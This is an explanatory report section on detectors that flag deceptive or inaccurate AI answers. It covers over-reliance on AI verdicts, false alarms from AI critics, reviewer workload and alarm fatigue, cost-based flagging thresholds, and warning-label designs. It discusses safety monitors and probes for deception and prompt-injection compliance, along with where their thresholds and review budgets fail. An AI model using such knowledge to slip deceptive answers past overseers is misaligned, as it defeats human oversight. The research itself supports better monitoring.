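Overseers of AI can make the opposite mistake and trust the detector too much. Google DeepMind researchers tested this by asking people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was low. People were more accurate on those 280, so the researchers assigned those sentences to human raters and varied how much of the fact-checker's work each group could see.

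| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, even though the same AI had chosen the evidence. It was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The results for when the AI was wrong combine false alarms, where it called an accurate sentence inaccurate, with misses, where it called an inaccurate sentence accurate, so they don't measure the effect of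 false alarms alone.

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment after the same pool of raters had gained practice. Without help, raters now judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. This does not fit a cry-wolf effect, in which raters would learn to ignore the verdicts and so would be unaffected by them. However, practice at checking facts does not necessarily teach raters which of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

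Two later studies also found that AI help improves people's accuracy mainly when the AI is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a nonsignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Splitting the questions into smaller parts, with the AI answering the parts on which it had high confidence, did not improve results on any of the three deception-detection tests.

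Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting lies and unsafe plans. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, groups of three raters gave the right answer 36.7% of the time without its suggestions and 20.6% of the time with them. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without suggestions and 81.2% with them. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with suggestions, so raters who saw them were apparently more inclined to judge plans safe. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't show that the suggestions caused these differences.

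Telling people that the AI makes mistakes doesn't necessarily stop them from trusting its wrong answers. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

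### Critics that find errors that aren't there

An AI critic looks for errors in an answer and sometimes reports ones that don't exist. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often. Critiques with more comments were more likely to include both a real bug and a spurious one.

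Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their finished reviews contained fewer false alarms (invented bugs and trivial complaints) than CriticGPT's own. But these reviews still contained more false alarms than reviews people wrote without help, so the reviewers had missed some of CriticGPT's mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater found similarly serious faults in only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore pointed people to many real faults, but about three quarters of its reports in this test were wrong, too minor to matter much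 or unconvincing to the reviewer. Some of the 24% may also have been false alarms that the reviewer believed.

Later AI critics have become more accurate on some tasks. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The best system for astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and the best for machine learning caught 81%. On copies without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and complaints about the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. An overseer who can't follow the mathematics would find these complaints especially hard to dismiss.

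Combining several AI critics catches more errors, but a reviewer who reads the pooled reports also has to deal with every critic's false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best critic caught 71 of them, and all the critics together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

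Some apparent false alarms point to real errors that are missing from the answer key. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), an AI judge looked for errors in answers based on source documents. People reviewed 25 cases in which the judge had flagged an answer that avoided a planted falsehood. In 22 cases, the answer contained a different, real error. Two others were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. An overseer who checks a detector against an incomplete answer key could lose trust in it even when it is working well.

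### The workload for reviewers

False alarms also take up overseers' time. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 answers a day and flags 80% of bad answers and 4% of good ones, and each flag takes five minutes to check. Even if every answer were good, overseers would spend about 33 hours a day checking 400 flags. The table shows the workload when some answers are bad.

| | 1% of answers bad | 5% of answers bad |
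|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 396 | 380 |
| Bad answers flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Total checking time | 40 hours | 65 hours |
| Checking time per bad answer found | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

At the lower base rate, checking the flags would take five people a full eight-hour day, and they would spend about 33 of those 40 hours on good answers. Two reviewers could properly check only 192 of the 476 flags, leaving 284 unchecked, including about 48 bad answers. They could instead spend two minutes on each flag, but they would make more mistakes. Either choice would look like a cry-wolf effect in the company's records, even if both reviewers trusted the detector as much as they should.

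Five minutes may be too little time to review difficult work. Human reviewers in the CriticGPT study took a median of about 50 minutes per piece of code. At that rate, checking the 476 flags would take about 50 full-time reviewers.

A detector with many false alarms can still save work compared with checking at random. *ACT as Human* (2025) used AI critics to choose which machine-made labels people should check. In a collection of about 50,000 pictures, the best critic sent people 2,692 labels that were already correct, while random selection sent them 4,866.

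### From doubting answers to ignoring flags

When a detector is new, people may therefore assume that most of its flags are right and doubt accurate answers too much. Once they have seen many wrong flags, they may stop doubting accurate answers but also let bad ones through.

The speed of this change depends on how many flags a person sees and how often she learns the outcome. Suppose a new overseer assumes that 90% of flags are right, and gives this assumption as much weight as ten flags he has checked himself. His estimate of the detector's precision is then

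(9 + correct flags seen) / (10 + flags checked).

With the detector above and 1% of answers bad, only about 17% of flags are right. A reviewer who starts out expecting 90% of flags to be right can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. About 16 of those will be right, which lowers his estimate to 24%. His confidence that a typical flagged answer is accurate therefore rises from 10% to 76%, close to the 83% that the detector's error rates justify.

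So far he has learned correctly, and he has lost most of his excessive doubt about accurate answers. But he may now stop checking flagged answers. A flagged answer is still about 17 times as likely to be bad as an average one, so he would lose most of the detector's benefit by ignoring the flags.

A user who asks the same system ten questions a day would see a flag about every two days. She would need nearly seven months to see 96 flags, and even then her estimate would change only if she checked the answers.

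Experiments with AI support only the first part of this sequence. People lowered their belief in true headlines that chatbots wrongly called false, and raters followed wrong verdicts from an AI fact-checker. No study appears to have exposed the same people to wrong deception flags for months and measured both their belief in accurate answers and their response to true flags. The second part is an inference from alarm experiments and from hospital overrides, which are weaker evidence for it. In the alarm experiments, people usually learned quickly whether an alarm was true, and the alarms were about a machine's condition rather than the honesty of an answer.

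A low response to flags doesn't by itself show that people have learned to ignore them. In an experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people resisted accusations from a lie detector that they knew was 89% accurate. To identify a cry-wolf effect, researchers would need to show that people respond less to true flags as they discover more false ones.

Repeated flags could also change what people think of the chatbot. A user who sees "possibly deceptive" every other day for a year, and never checks whether the flags are right, may conclude that the chatbot often lies. An overseer who discovers that most flags are wrong has a reason to blame the detector instead. The same detector could therefore lead overseers to ignore true flags while users still doubt accurate answers.

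## Where should the threshold for flagging be set?

The people who run a detector can change its threshold without retraining it. A lower threshold catches more bad answers but also flags more good ones. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an answer is bad, given its score from the detector. Suppose a false alarm costs C(FA), a miss costs C(M), and correct outcomes cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the answer is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C(FA). The expected cost of not flagging is p · C(M). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

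(1 − p) · C(FA) < p · C(M), and so p > C(FA) / [C(FA) + C(M)].

Elkan (2001) sets out this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Under this rule, flagging an answer can be right even when the answer is probably good. Elkan writes that a bank can similarly be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

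Under signal detection theory, an answer should be flagged when its score is more than [(1 − b) / b] × [C(FA) / C(M)] times as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. Here b is the base rate of bad answers, and C(FA) and C(M) are the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss. A reader can use the same minimum likelihood ratio to decide whether to doubt an answer. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). The full version also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

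Swets and colleagues illustrate the choice with breast cancer. In their example, following up every woman with more than a 5% chance of cancer finds 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95% of cancers but alarms half of the healthy women. If 5% of the women had cancer, the lower threshold would cause 38 more false alarms for each extra cancer it found. Lowering the threshold would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer were more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

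### A worked example

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and missing a bad answer does nine times as much harm as flagging a good one, which mostly wastes checking time. The detector should then flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being bad. Before the detector runs, the odds are 19 to 1 that an answer is good, so it should flag an answer only if the score is at least about 2.1 times (19 × 1/9) as likely for a bad answer as for a good one.

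Now suppose the company also counts the harm done when people stop believing good answers, and so rates the total harm of a false alarm at 3. The threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%, and the required likelihood ratio to about 6.3. Although the detector and the chatbot haven't changed, the company needs evidence three times as strong because it now considers a false alarm three times as harmful.

The table shows how this affects 10,000 answers if the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold flagging 4% of good answers also flags 80% of bad ones.

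| | Flag above 10% | Flag above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 422 | 360 |
| Bad answers missed | 78 | 140 |
| Good answers flagged | 537 | 212 |
| Precision | 44% | 63% |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 | 1,239 | 1,472 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 3 | 2,313 | 1,896 |

Precision is well above the threshold in both columns because most flagged answers score higher than the minimum.

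These thresholds apply to real probabilities. *To do or not to do*, a 2021 paper on cost-sensitive decisions, stresses that the cost rule doesn't work with scores that only rank cases from least to most suspicious. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of good and bad answers, its scores also need correcting for the real base rate. At a 5% base rate, a score of about 0.68 from such a probe means a 10% chance that the answer is bad. A company that set the cut-off at a score of 0.10 would flag answers with as little as a 0.6% chance of being bad.

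### What a false alarm costs

The simplest cost to count is checking time, which people spend on correct flags as well as false alarms. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, an easy mistake to make here by counting checking time only for false alarms. If checking costs c, an undetected bad answer costs L, and checking always reveals the truth, a check is worthwhile when p, the probability that the answer is bad, is greater than c/L.

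Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a term for this, so that review is worthwhile only when

p > c/L + r,

where r is the chance that an item is still wrong after review. Suppose a check takes five minutes and an error would take 100 minutes to put right. Perfect reviewers should check anything with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If 10% of items would still be wrong after review, the threshold is 15%.

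A false alarm also does harm when someone rejects a good answer because of it. In the DeVerna experiment, wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines by about 13 percentage points, or roughly one reader in eight. If rejecting a good answer does 16 units of harm and one reader in eight rejects it, a wrong flag adds 2 units of harm on average. That would raise the harm from a false alarm from 1 to 3, as in the worked example. A correct flag likewise helps only the readers who act on it, so C(M) should include only the harm that a flag would prevent.

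Finally, a false alarm may make people respond less to later flags. Suppose one more false alarm lowers the chance that a reviewer acts on each later true flag by 0.1 percentage points. If 200 true flags are still to come, and acting on each would prevent 9 units of harm, this adds 0.001 × 200 × 9 = 1.8 units to the harm from the false alarm. The added harm would be close to zero if the reviewer were about to leave the job or already ignored every flag. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how many flags the reviewer has already seen and how many are still to come. The threshold affects both numbers, so a formula that assumes the same harm for every false alarm is only a first approximation.

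Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, studied this problem for weather warnings. If people ignore a constant share of warnings, the best threshold stays the same, because an ignored warning neither costs nor prevents anything. The threshold should rise when false alarms make people less responsive. In their simplest model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, t. If responding costs almost nothing, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

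t(1 − t²),

which is highest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%. With people who always responded, the best threshold would be close to zero.

In a more realistic version, where responding cost 1% of the possible loss, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% could cut the average cost by more than half. But the saving was less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith add that if people react to recent false alarms, the best threshold will change over time.

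The worked example gives a similar result. Suppose each false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit. If people act on every flag, the 10% threshold reduces total loss by 3,261 units compared with showing no flags, and the 25% threshold reduces it by 3,028. If they instead act on a share of flags equal to the precision, as most students in the Bliss experiment roughly did, the reduction is only about 1,400 units at the 10% threshold and about 1,900 at the 25% threshold.

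Nobody knows how large this effect is for deception flags. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated flood warnings in which every false alarm lowered trust by a fixed amount. Trust affected the results more when floods were rare, and also when forecasts were more accurate. However, the researchers chose the size of the drop themselves, and they cite an experiment and a survey that found little or no cry-wolf effect.

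### Different thresholds for different readers

The table applies the cost rule to three uses of the detector with bell-curve scores. The costs are invented.

| Use | Base rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Flag above | Likelihood ratio needed | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual question about train times | 5% | 1 | 50% | 19 | 56% | 0.8% |
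| Question about a medicine | 5% | 20 | 4.8% | 0.95 | 91% | 10% |
| Safety review for rare deception | 0.1% | 500 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 85% | 6% |

Trusting a wrong answer about a train and ignoring a correct one do about equal harm, since either can make someone miss the train, so the detector should flag only answers that are more likely bad than good. The woman with the headache should see many more flags, because an overdose could seriously harm her and she can phone a pharmacist to check.

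A low threshold isn't always right for medical answers. If a wrong flag might lead someone to stop taking a drug they need, a false alarm could be nearly as harmful as a miss. *RODS* (2025) suggests a lower threshold for medical imaging, but its software automatically corrects suspected hallucinations in generated images, and in its tests the correction did not appear to make normal images worse. False alarms do much less harm there than when a patient sees a warning and has to decide what to do.

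For the safety reviewer, missing a deceptive answer is very harmful, but only 10 of 10,000 answers are deceptive. The detector flags eight or nine of them along with about 590 honest ones, so only about 1.4% of flags are right. Checking every flag for five minutes would take about 50 hours.

Users and overseers may need different thresholds for the same answer. An overseer with reference material can clear a false alarm in a few minutes without the user hearing about it, whereas a user who can't check may go on doubting a good answer. This is a reason to flag answers to overseers at a lower threshold than to users. But overseers see far more flags, so additional false alarms may weaken their response to flags more than they would weaken users' and take time away from other cases. If overseers have too little time or are starting to ignore flags, their threshold may have to rise.

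One detector can serve both overseers and users. A company might send overseers the answers with more than a 10% chance of being bad, and show users a flag only above 50%. Swets and colleagues describe setting two or three thresholds for actions of increasing seriousness. The threshold can also vary by answer, since *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the consequences of misclassification can differ from case to case.

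Users could choose the threshold themselves. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target, t, and penalizing each mistake by t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so the model should withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which matches the first threshold in the worked example. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to adjust to whatever target a user states, whereas many earlier training methods built in a single risk tolerance.

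### Review budgets

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the cost rule directly to decide which computer-security alerts to escalate. Other researchers limit the number of false alarms or reviews instead of estimating how bad each mistake would be. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, treat the threshold as adjustable to the reviewers' capacity. They compare monitors by how many harmful conversations each catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. *HALMES* (2026), a system for reducing hallucinations in models that process images, uses the threshold that catches as many hallucination-prone passages as possible within a false-alarm limit.

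A review budget implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. Suppose two safety reviewers can check 192 flags a day. If they take the 192 highest-scoring answers in the rare-deception example, they will see about seven of the ten deceptive ones. Stopping there amounts to treating a miss as about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. If the company thinks a miss is 500 times as bad, it should pay for more reviewers.

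*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a team with time for k reviews should choose the k cases where review would reduce expected losses most, provided the estimated probabilities of error are well calibrated. These aren't always the answers most likely to be wrong. If a wrong medicine answer causes 20 times the loss of a wrong train time, a medicine answer with a 3% chance of being wrong deserves review before a train time with a 40% chance, as long as both take equally long to check.

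Keeping false alarms below a set limit can also be difficult. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. One probe usually scored unsafe attempts above safe ones, with a ranking score of 0.922 out of 1, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 unsafe cases. Gao also calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to establish, with 95% confidence, that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%. The study did not measure the burden of false alarms on reviewers.

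In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. They had first given the miss rate a weight of 1, but the probes missed too many attacks. For one type of probe, raising that weight to 5 cut the miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests from 0.2% to 0.7%.

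These weights count the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but attacks are very rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as wrongly flagging an ordinary request.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

If a miss could be disastrous, a detector may be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. The worldspiritsockpuppet blog post *how much should the ideal person* argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worthwhile to prevent it. In a similar calculation by Roulston and Smith, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by answering an alarm, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should then cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so as many as 90% of his alarms could be false.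 *Removable Defects* (2026) argues more generally that a detector should flag more readily as the stakes rise, and concludes that a system whose threshold can't be changed is badly designed.

The argument depends on people responding to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. If everyone answers the false alarms but the response is half as strong when the wolf comes, the village can justify about 49 false alarms instead of 99. The limit also halves if reviewers check every flag but recognize only half of the deceptive answers.

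Reviewers may stop responding to flags when very few are right. The students in the Manzey experiment ignored most alarms when 10% were true, and in the rare-deception example only 1.4% of flags are right. Reviewers who can check the answers may keep responding longer. But if reviewers stop, lowering the threshold further will produce more flags without catching more deception.

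## Which designs protect trust in accurate answers?

A company that sets a threshold must also decide what people see when an answer crosses it. A design protects trust in accurate answers if people accept at least as many of them as before and still reject false ones. Many studies measure only how much people trust the system, but a higher rating may just mean that people have become easier to convince.

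### Graded flags

A likelihood alarm shows how probable a problem is, for example with yellow and red lights, whereas a simple flag looks the same whether an answer barely crosses the threshold or is almost certainly false. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms on people who had to track a target while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. The alarms helped them divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

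Grading should help accurate answers because most false alarms have scores just above the threshold. The table splits the flags from the earlier threshold example, in which 500 of 10,000 answers are bad.

| Flag | Good answers | Bad answers | Warranted belief in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single flag, above 10% | 537 | 422 | 56% |
| Weak flag, 10% to 25% | 325 | 62 | 84% |
| Strong flag, above 25% | 212 | 360 | 37% |

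Graded flags raise a calibrated reader's average belief in the 537 wrongly flagged answers from 56% to about 65%, and lower her average belief in the 422 correctly flagged ones from 56% to about 44%.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether people use the extra information. They had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant that filled 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. Every alarm system gave 68 alerts, but some students had one kind of alert and others had two or three. The students couldn't inspect the containers. The last two columns are estimates based on how often each kind of alert was right.

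| Kinds of alert | Alerts acted on | Good containers repaired needlessly | Faulty containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 | 22 | 16 |
| Two | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| Three | 29 | 9 | 20 |

Both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced the number of faults students missed. With three kinds of alert, students acted on all 16 red alerts, which were right 88% of the time, but on only one of the 34 yellow alerts, which were right 18% of the time. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that these students may have treated yellow as "no alert", in which case a single alert with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. With AI answers, people might ignore every weak flag, including those on false answers.

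### Adding a probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and between 53% and 68% of its recommendations were false alarms, depending on the group. The experiment found a moderate cry-wolf effect among 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference to people's decisions or their willingness to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both.

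Explaining the advice doesn't seem to work as well. In a related experiment with 164 students, neither the arithmetic behind the recommendations nor an account of their long-run benefits improved trust or decisions. Among another 170 students, those who saw the advice with a probability made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature forecast. The phrasings "a 20% chance" and "20 out of 100 days like this" worked about equally well.

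But low probabilities can be too reassuring. In one version of the task, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%, yet between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only the temperature. A label saying "20% likely to be wrong" might likewise lead the woman with the headache to take the tablets when she ought to phone the pharmacist. The label could also include advice to phone, but in the salting task, people who saw both advice and a probability took this kind of risk about as often as people who saw neither.

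### Calibrating the score

A probability can mislead people unless it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed error rate. If a detector rates a group of answers 20% likely to be wrong, about 20% of them should turn out to be wrong. A company can check this by verifying a sample of answers, grouping them by the detector's probability and counting the errors in each group. These results are for an invented detector.

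| Stated chance of error | Answers | Wrong answers | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| 50% | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| 90% | 200 | 70 | 35% |

The detector ranks the groups correctly but overstates the risk in all of them. A user who accepts the 90% figure will have only 10% confidence in an answer when 65% is warranted. That 55-point gap is erosion for each of the 130 accurate answers in the last row. The company can fix this without retraining the detector by showing the observed rate instead of the score. But the last row contains only 200 answers, so the true rate there could plausibly be from 28% to 42%.

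A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 5% of answers were wrong, a detector that gave every answer a 5% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A score can also be right on average but too high for medicines and too low for travel, so the company should check each subject separately. In interviews about confidence labels, some users took a percentage to mean the share of the answer that was correct.

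### Marking phrases

If one date in a biography is wrong, a flag on the whole answer also casts doubt on the correct details around it. In the earlier example of an answer with 20 correct details, a single false alarm would flag all 20 if the warning covered the whole answer, while marking individual phrases would wrongly flag two on average. Phrase marks help less with the paracetamol answer, where only one detail matters.

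*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of marking on 208 IBM employees. Participants read answers that mixed true and false statements, next to a source text that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. They saw each answer unmarked and then with each kind of marking, and most liked the version that colored every phrase on a scale from red to green.

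This version raised trust in the AI from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in one experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in a second. It made answers seem significantly easier to check only in the first experiment. In the second, showing a score for every word made checking seem harder.

These results show that trust rose, but not that it became better placed, because participants never had to accept or reject a statement. They may reasonably have given the AI credit for pointing out its own mistakes, but the answers they trusted more still contained those mistakes. Do and colleagues suggest that marking helped calibrate trust, because people who had first rated the answer as accurate lowered their trust and the others raised it. But people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones the second time anyway, and only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other had first rated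 the answer as accurate. The researchers also calculated the scores from the correct text, so the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms.

### Hiding doubtful text

A system could remove a doubtful statement instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees biographies written by ChatGPT, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions and judged whether particular statements were correct. They had a link to Wikipedia.

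| Version | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful text highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable text highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful text replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful text made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

People made significantly better judgments when doubtful text was removed or made vaguer than when it was highlighted, but not significantly better than when it was left unmarked. The share of correct statements that people rejected didn't differ significantly between versions, so there is no clear evidence that any version helped people accept accurate information. Trust was higher partly because the biographies were more accurate. Participants also had less reason to accept an error later if they had never seen it in the text.

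Highlighting did surprisingly badly, given that every highlight marked a real error. People who saw the highlights opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of biographies, compared with 56% to 60% in the other groups. They may have relied on the highlights instead of checking, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A real detector would also hide accurate text. An average biography in this study had about 19 correct facts and 15 wrong ones. At the rates Obeso and colleagues measured for their LoRA probe, hiding would remove about two of the correct facts and leave four of the wrong ones in place. A study that measured only belief in the remaining text would not count the correct facts that were removed. The woman with the headache can't use an answer that reads "the usual maximum is [..]", and one that reads "a few grams" could be dangerous. Do and Geyer suggest letting readers hover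 over the answer to see the hidden text, but nobody appears to have tested this with deception flags.

### Sources and explanations

A system can also show people evidence and let them judge for themselves. This worked well for raters who saw only the evidence an AI fact-checker had found. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 308 members of the public. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

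| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant. The rise for correct answers was not significant by itself, so there is stronger evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers than that they help people accept right ones.

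The best design depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people answered correctly 53% of the time with sources alone and 52% with sources and explanations. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would answer correctly 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with both.

These sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, so false or irrelevant links could do harm.

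Some explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. But none of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to believe correct answers.

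Explanations could also argue both for and against the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to university entrance problems mostly too hard for them to solve. Giving only arguments for the AI's answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong ones from 54% to 58%. Giving both kinds of argument raised acceptance of correct answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.

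Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided arguments improved both results, but their figures show that a summary of the AI's reasoning did too, with people accepting 66% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from showing people both sides.

### Showing how much is sourced

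In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a panel beside the text that shows how many of its claims have support, such as "5/5". Like a "TRUE" stamp, the panel shows when claims have support, so it could raise belief in accurate answers as well as lower belief in false ones. In a test, 81 people each rated three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

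| Display | Accurate texts | Fabricated texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Panel showing verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The panel had by far the best results in both columns, but the researchers had set it to be right every time. They also didn't test every topic with every display. For example, the only fabricated text shown with the panel was about matcha tea, so some of the difference could come from the topics.

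The researchers' working system performed much worse. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and calculates

score = (1 − P) · tanh[(1/5) Σ (support for each claim)^1.2],

where P measures how often the AI contradicts itself when it answers the same question several times. The function tanh keeps the score below 1. Support is higher when reputable websites closely match the claim.

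The "provenance density" formula doesn't measure the share of claims that have support, despite its name. A text with five claims, each fully supported by one reputable source, scores about 0.76 if the AI is consistent. Adding 20 unsupported claims to the text doesn't change the score.

In a test on 200 AI answers, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen hallucination only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If people trusted this version as much as they trusted the perfect panel, they would doubt many accurate answers without good reason.

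### The words on the label

A label should describe what the detector checked. No published experiment appears to have compared the three labels below on accurate AI answers, so the last column is a prediction.

| Label | When it is appropriate | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "Not verified" | A search found too little evidence | The answer is untrue |
| "May be inaccurate" | A fact-checker found a possible error | Any answer without this label is complete and honest |
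| "May be deceptive" | A monitor found signs of intent to mislead | The facts are wrong, and so are the chatbot's other answers |

"Not verified" is the mildest warning, but Zhang and colleagues warn that people may confuse "unverified" with "untrue". New findings, oral histories and facts recorded in less common languages often have few online sources, so people would be more likely to mistake accurate answers about them for false ones.

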